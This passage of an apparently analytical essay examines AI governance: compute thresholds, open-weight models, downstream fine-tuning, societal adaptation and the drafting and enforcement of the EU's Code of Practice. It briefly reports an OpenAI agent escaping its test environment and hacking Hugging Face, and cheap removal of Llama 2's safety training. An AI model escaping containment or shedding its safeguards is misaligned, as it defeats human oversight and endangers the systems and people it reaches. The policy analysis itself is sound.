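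If the developer had stopped at 15 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10^24 and the EU's presumption of systemic risk would not have applied, although the model would have been almost as capable. In an article for Lawfare in January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek called compute "just a proxy" for capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to refine the target over time by also considering a model's training data, how many people use it, and whether it is likely to have particular dangerous capabilities. A compute threshold alone can miss capable biological models. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, but took less than 10^23 operations to train. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold at that level for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

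Regulators can't get a better measure of risk than compute early enough, because capability tests need a model to test and nobody can count a model's users before its release. Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, concluded that compute should serve as an "initial filter". Under their proposal, a company whose model crosses the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and examine the model closely, and the results would decide which safeguards it needs. So if tests found nothing dangerous in the 100-billion-parameter model, the 1.2 × 10^25 operations used to train it would not justify restricting it.

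This answers much of the usual complaint about thresholds. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that thresholds are the best available means of limiting the burden of regulation. They exempt nearly everyone, because Sastry and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million at cloud prices in early 2024. But an initial filter has to pass the right models on to the second stage, and both the EU and American thresholds now have some trouble doing that.

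### Too many models above the line

In a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, Anderljung and the other chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. They thought the 10^25 compute threshold may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but that it "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models".

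*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a GovAI forecast on which Anderljung gave feedback, supports them. It projects the growth of AI computing and divides that computing among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives its median estimates of how many models developers will have released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

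| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The figures in the table are for models, whereas the chairs were counting providers, and one provider may release dozens of models. Some of the models will also never be on sale in Europe. The number of companies under the EU's rules will therefore grow much more slowly than the number of models in the table. Many of those models, however, will be far less capable than the best ones.

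The chairs named four remedies:

- raising the threshold;
- giving companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption that a model poses systemic risk;
- exploring thresholds that use something other than compute, including capabilities;
- announcing that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help for about two years, since the median forecast for that threshold in 2028 is close to the one for 10^25 in 2026. A threshold that moves with the largest model would last longer, because Kumar and Manning found that 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest, with no upward trend. But like other definitions of the frontier by comparison, it could let a dangerous model drop out of the rules. A fast way to contest the presumption seems the most useful of the four options, since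 it keeps compute as the first filter but bases the final decision on evidence about the particular model.

### Frontier models below the line

The American threshold now has the opposite problem of being too high. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included some models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the company's training compute. A rule that starts at 10^26 would miss most of that year's Claude models, while the EU's threshold, which had looked too low, may still catch them.

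Heim and Koessler had expected this kind of conflict over where to set a single compute threshold. There is reason to lower the threshold as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, but also reason to raise it as cheaper computing brings smaller companies above it.

Developers have also found ways to improve a model after its main training run, and to get better answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. Kumar and Manning assumed that training released models would take 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 but only 30% in the two years after that, as running models and experimenting with them took a larger share. A limit on training compute doesn't account for these changes. The Code partly addresses this by listing the compute used to run a model as a possible trigger for extra tests.

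The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. That seems right for any agreement that relies on finding every dangerous training run, because the 10,000 old chips in the example above are far easier to hide than a cluster ten times the size. Belfield had already conceded that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposed institutions "much less motivating". But companies still need enormous data centres to serve millions of customers and run thousands of experiments. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Governments can still use chips to identify the leading developers, even if they can no longer tell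 from a training run which model is dangerous.

Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on a model's loss after its initial training, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. But Kaplan pointed out that it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can have very different capabilities.

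A more radical answer is to regulate companies instead of models, for instance any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that rules tied to a model's characteristics quickly go out of date, and that capabilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the compute used to run it. Regulating companies would cover models they use only internally, and it fits Anderljung's more recent work on auditing whole companies. It would miss a small firm that built something dangerous cheaply or modified somebody else's model. California combines the two approaches by placing the heaviest duties on companies that both train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

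### Who should have access

According to a 2024 analysis on GovAI's website, falling costs let more groups reproduce what the leaders could do a year or two earlier, but also help the leaders push further ahead. A dangerous capability therefore tends to reach a few large companies first and many other people later. Rules for frontier developers work best in the time between, and much of Anderljung's other research is about how to use that time.

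One option is to restrict who can use the capability. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Anderljung and Julian Hazell, describes a "misuse-use tradeoff", in which a restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. Suppose 100,000 businesses use a model to write marketing emails and 100 criminals use it for phishing. A rule that drives away a tenth of each group would stop 10,000 businesses and ten criminals, who can write their own emails anyway. Restrictions are easier to justify for a model that predicts new toxins, because perhaps a few thousand chemists have a good reason to use it, checking their credentials is not much trouble, and a single misuse could kill many people.

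Anderljung and Hazell thought restrictions on AI capabilities were justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. They also considered every step a criminal must complete, since the easiest one to block, such as buying a controlled chemical, may have nothing to do with AI. Their three conditions are sensible, but applying them depends on estimates of harm that people dispute, as they also do in the debate over open weights.

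An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, including Anderljung, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that openness had done far more good than harm in software and in AI so far. It lets outsiders inspect models, speeds up research and spreads control. But they expected the risks of some future models to outweigh these benefits, and argued that developers should not release the weights of such models, at least at first. They suggested intermediate options, such as giving selected researchers deeper access. Anderljung and Korinek likewise called the open release of models behind the frontier "an important public good" but urged "great restraint" at the frontier.

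The argument rests largely on the facts that developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them and that safeguards are easy to remove. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single graphics chip and about $200, and the model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that most studies had not measured it. Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but the two sides largely agree on the principle, because Anderljung and his co-authors also count an ability as dangerous only if it adds to what people could do without the model. They disagree about when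 open models will become dangerous by that standard, and about who should bear the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues have the stronger argument about the burden of proof when the possible harm is extreme, since a developer who waits can still release the weights later.

Jeremy Howard's worry about concentrated power also applies here, and a promise to share access with researchers does little to address it. Restraint may also not achieve much for long, because an open model matched GPT-3 after about two years and one country's restraint doesn't bind developers elsewhere.

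Even when a model's weights are not open, downstream developers often fine-tune or otherwise modify it. They may add dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung argue that regulating all downstream developers directly would be impractical, because they are numerous and varied, and that it could stifle innovation. The paper therefore puts most of the responsibility on the original developers, who could, for example, limit which modifications customers may make. Direct rules may also be justified for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

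That works only while the original developer controls the weights. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, whoever modifies a model counts as the new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, a third would be 4 × 10^24 operations. The people who stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 used far less than a third of its training compute. Such a threshold covers companies that have nearly built a new model, but not the changes that need little compute and may matter most for misuse.

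### Living with capabilities that have spread

If restrictions only delay the spread of a capability, society has to use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues with Anderljung as senior author, defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It sorts measures by where they interrupt the path from a capability to its consequences. Some aim to avoid harmful use, others to keep it from causing damage, and the rest to remedy damage already done.

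A criminal group might use a freely available model to attack a regional power grid. Police can help avoid the attack by tracing payments to such groups and prosecuting their members, which makes an attempt riskier. The grid operator can defend against it by using similar AI to find and repair flaws in its own software before the attackers exploit them, and by keeping its most important controls off the internet. If the power still fails, the harm can be remedied with generators at hospitals, staff who have practised restarting the grid by hand, and compensation for those who suffered losses. None of these measures requires knowing which model the attackers used or who trained it.

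Restrictions and adaptation support each other. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that could secure their software, which gave defenders a head start they could not have had if the weights had been public from the first day. But adaptation works better in some areas than in others. A software company can repair a flaw in days, though a small hospital may take months to install the update. Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent engineered viruses by screening out dangerous sequences, but if one gets through, developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than a software update. Anderljung's case for keeping a capability from spreading is therefore strongest in biology, where doing so may be getting harder. GovAI warned in April 2026 that coding agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying harmful biological AI tools or building their own.

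AI agents require another kind of adaptation because they can make phone calls, buy goods online and carry out other plans with little supervision. People dealing with an agent may not know whose it is or whether it is safe to deal with. In three papers from 2024 and 2025, Alan Chan, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers that link them to whoever is responsible for them and show any safety certificates, that operators keep logs of what agents do, and that shared technical systems make it possible to trace harmful actions and sometimes undo them. Criminals will not register their agents voluntarily, so the scheme depends on banks, shops and websites refusing to deal with agents that lack an identifier. It also raises the same privacy problem as compute governance, because a log of everything an agent has done reveals what its user wanted.

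## From predicting the EU's influence to drafting its rules

The EU is where Anderljung has come closest to making rules himself, and his work there began with a forecast. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* whether the Act would change how the rest of the world treats AI. The law professor Anu Bradford had named this kind of influence the Brussels Effect. A well-known case is the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, after which 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to delete their data and to take it elsewhere.

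The term covers two effects. In the de facto effect, companies follow EU rules in other countries even though no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

### When rules spread

A de facto effect requires an EU rule that is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects. Companies must then decide to stay in the EU, which is more likely if the market is large and customers keep buying when prices rise. They must also decide to sell the EU-compliant version of their product elsewhere, which depends mostly on how much it would cost to maintain two versions.

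Suppose a company earns €100 million a year outside the EU from its original product. Selling the EU-compliant version there instead would earn €97 million and cost an extra €1 million to keep compliant, leaving €96 million. Maintaining the original alongside the compliant version would cost €6 million, leaving €94 million, so the company sells the compliant version everywhere. But if the EU only required a notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, the company could show it only to Europeans at almost no cost. Tesla similarly used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe. A second version could be very expensive if a rule affects how a company trains a foundation model, because it could require a second training run.

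Siegmann and Anderljung described four routes to a de jure effect. Governments may copy a law they think is good, or the EU may promote its rules in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. The EU may also make trade or market access depend on similar laws, though Siegmann and Anderljung thought this implausible for AI.

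Their predictions about companies were cautious:

| Part of the draft Act | De facto effect expected? |
|---|---|
| AI in products already under safety law, such as medical devices and toys | Likely, if the requirements are new |
| General-purpose systems that could have high-risk uses | Likely for some, depending on the final law and on whether compliance affects early training |
| AI that hires or manages workers | Plausible |
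| Remote biometric identification and legal technology | Perhaps |
| Notices about chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, but probably weak |
| Mostly governmental or regional uses, such as policing and credit scoring | Probably not |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Probably not |

They thought the most important de jure effect might be that the requirements for high-risk systems became an international "gold standard". They considered China more likely than the US federal government to borrow from the Act, and thought California might plausibly do so too. The forecast is hard to score because they gave no probabilities and because "likely for some" comes true if only a few companies comply.

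Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected less influence, as the title of Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* shows. He and Anderljung debated the question at an event held by the German think tank SNV. Almada and Radu (2024) went further in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, arguing that the Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy.

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the details of EU law mattered to everyone, and they urged AI researchers outside the EU to help get them right. Anderljung got the chance to do so two years later.

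### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The April 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It had no rules for a model like GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything. Siegmann and Anderljung noticed that this might change, since France had just proposed duties for such systems during its presidency of the EU Council. ChatGPT appeared three months after their report and made the matter urgent.

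The European Parliament wanted to write duties for foundation models into the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, because they did not want to subject the models to untested norms. The negotiators combined the two approaches, putting the main duties in the Act and leaving the details to a code of practice.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes above the compute threshold, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements. A provider can follow the Code to show that it complies, although this is not conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to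 show another adequate way of complying.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these duties, appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to write the Code. It set up four working groups, one each on transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and providers' internal risk management and governance. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the governance group, under Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament.

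The AI Office received 427 submissions before the drafting began, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts produced drafts in November, December and March. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. By then the three groups working on systemic risk had merged their work into one Safety and Security chapter. The other two chapters covered transparency and copyright.

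The experts may not disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing, so outsiders cannot attribute a particular clause to Anderljung, even one on governance.

### A new model under the Code

A company that has signed the Code and is training a model with systemic risk first needs a safety framework, according to the text of the chapter published by the Future of Life Institute. The framework must include a forecast of when the company will reach a level of risk that none of its models has reached before. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. During training the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation.

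The company must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model. In every case it has to examine four risks: cyberattacks; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. For each risk, it works out how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

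The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Suppose the company's limit is that novices using the model should manage no more than 40% of the steps in making a certain pathogen, and in tests they manage 33%. If users of its earlier models soon did ten points better than the testers had, it should plan for 43%, which is over the limit. It must then hold the model back or add safeguards, such as filtering answers or admitting only vetted customers, and assess the risk again.

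The company also has to protect the model's weights from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for insiders and for outside attackers as capable as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It has to prepare for an attack by a hostile state, which could spend far more, only if it expects one.

By the day of release, the company normally gives the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The company doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The report includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can compare the company's conclusions with what the model did. After release, the company gives outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It also updates the report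 at least every six months if the model is among its most capable and has changed.

If the model later contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to report it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Serious cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

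The company can meet the chapter's governance requirements by having a board committee oversee systemic risk, an executive in charge of research or products manage it, and another executive who runs neither monitor it. An internal auditor or someone similar checks these arrangements on the board's behalf.

Much of this resembles what Anderljung and his co-authors had proposed. The report on the model is much like a safety case, including the conditions under which it lapses. The risk levels are based on capabilities and may also use risk estimates, as he and Koessler had recommended, and outsiders get the deep access he had asked for in 2023. But companies' own safety policies already contained several of these ideas, and hundreds of people commented on the drafts, so the resemblance is little evidence of who wrote what. The Code is also milder than the regime in the 2023 paper, since each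 company sets its own limits and nobody needs a licence.

### Objections from both sides

A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. Meta then refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

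Kaplan had a point, because the chapter covers matters the Act doesn't mention, such as whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Formally, the Code is voluntary and Meta can comply in its own way. In practice, because it refused to sign, Meta must explain its methods to the AI Office and can expect more requests for information. The complaint about burden is weaker for this chapter, which applies to few companies, allows smaller ones to do less, and mostly calls for work that the leading developers say they already do. Mistral signed the Code despite its chief executive's support for a pause.

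Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act thought the Code was too weak. In March 2025, seven current and former members of the European Parliament and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states, wrote to the Commission about the third draft, which had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and contrary to what they had agreed. They argued that the drafters had confused the question of whether a model is capable enough to come under the rules with the question of which harms its provider must then consider.

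The final text includes part of what they wanted. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether such a risk is systemic, and it counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A model that discriminates in the same way that much weaker models do could fall outside this part of the chapter.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, is concerned instead about who is accountable for the result. The experts wrote the text, companies chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the member states' representatives assessed it as adequate. There was no formal vote, and nobody controlled every stage. Providers also had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants could only join large online meetings and submit written comments. Peukert thinks this special access was justified because providers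 know the technology best and are the only ones who can sign.

He sees the official approval at the end as the strongest source of legitimacy, but it came within three weeks, which suggests to him that the final text already crossed no one's red lines. If a company had persuaded the experts to drop a safeguard, the public would have no way to find out who asked for the change or why. Anderljung and his co-authors raised a similar worry about capture in 2023, and the five-year confidentiality rule makes it harder to settle.

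### From signatures to enforcement

In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter told the Commission that the Code would not be enough by itself. They wanted regular updates, for instance every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases, and a secure channel for whistleblowers. They also asked for a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development. The AI Office's safety unit, they said, should grow to 100 people and recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, with headhunters, trips to California and unusually high pay.

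The Commission has done some of this. By August 2026 the AI Office had opened a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Staffing seems to be further behind. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, though the chairs may have had a different unit in mind.

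Twenty-six companies initially signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. In 2026 a taskforce of signatories began discussing with the AI Office how to apply the Code.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Parliament and the member states had meanwhile amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI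 Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement against general-purpose models went ahead on the original date.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could even recall models.

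He was responding to that summer's break-ins by AI agents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

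Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. Signatories of the Code promised to manage risks throughout development, but a voluntary document cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. Anderljung has argued since 2023 that regulation must begin during development. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover part of that stage, even though it is the world's most developed set of rules for such models.

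### Testing the forecast of 2022

Because of the postponement, nobody can yet test the prediction Siegmann and Anderljung were surest of, which was about AI in regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models allow an earlier test, and they fit the conditions for a de facto effect well. A company usually trains one model for the whole world. Once it has tested that model and fixed a dangerous flaw to meet EU rules, it would save little by selling the unfixed version elsewhere. Disclosure need not spread in the same way, because the company can give its detailed report to the AI Office and publish only a summary.

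Companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. The Code drew on an existing practice of publishing safety policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the Act, and many other companies promised theirs at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Better evidence of the EU's influence would be a change that companies made after August 2025, applied worldwide, and had not already planned. Companies can also choose not to offer a product in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, though its main difficulty was with privacy law.

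The forecast was more accurate about where similar laws would follow. The US federal government has not copied the Act, while California's SB 53 shares several elements with the EU's rules. But California took its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order, not from the EU, and the similarities may come from shared sources rather than EU influence. The 2023 paper by Anderljung and his co-authors had proposed reporting duties and whistleblower protection before either law existed, and some of the same people advised both governments. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, was a vice-chair for the EU's Code and a lead writer of the expert report that informed SB 53.

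South Korea is a better candidate for EU influence. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI much like the EU's high-risk systems, and it requires labels on AI-generated content. But its maximum fine is only about $20,000, so even if Korea borrowed the EU's categories, it did not adopt comparable penalties. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties.

To distinguish EU influence from parallel development, a researcher would search other countries' laws for features peculiar to the EU, such as the Code's four compulsory risks or its reporting deadlines of two, five, ten and 15 days. These would be unlikely to appear by coincidence, and drafting records might show where legislators found them. The delay to the high-risk rules allows a similar test for companies. If medical device makers or hiring platforms upgrade their products worldwide shortly before the new dates,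 and not earlier, EU law is probably the reason.
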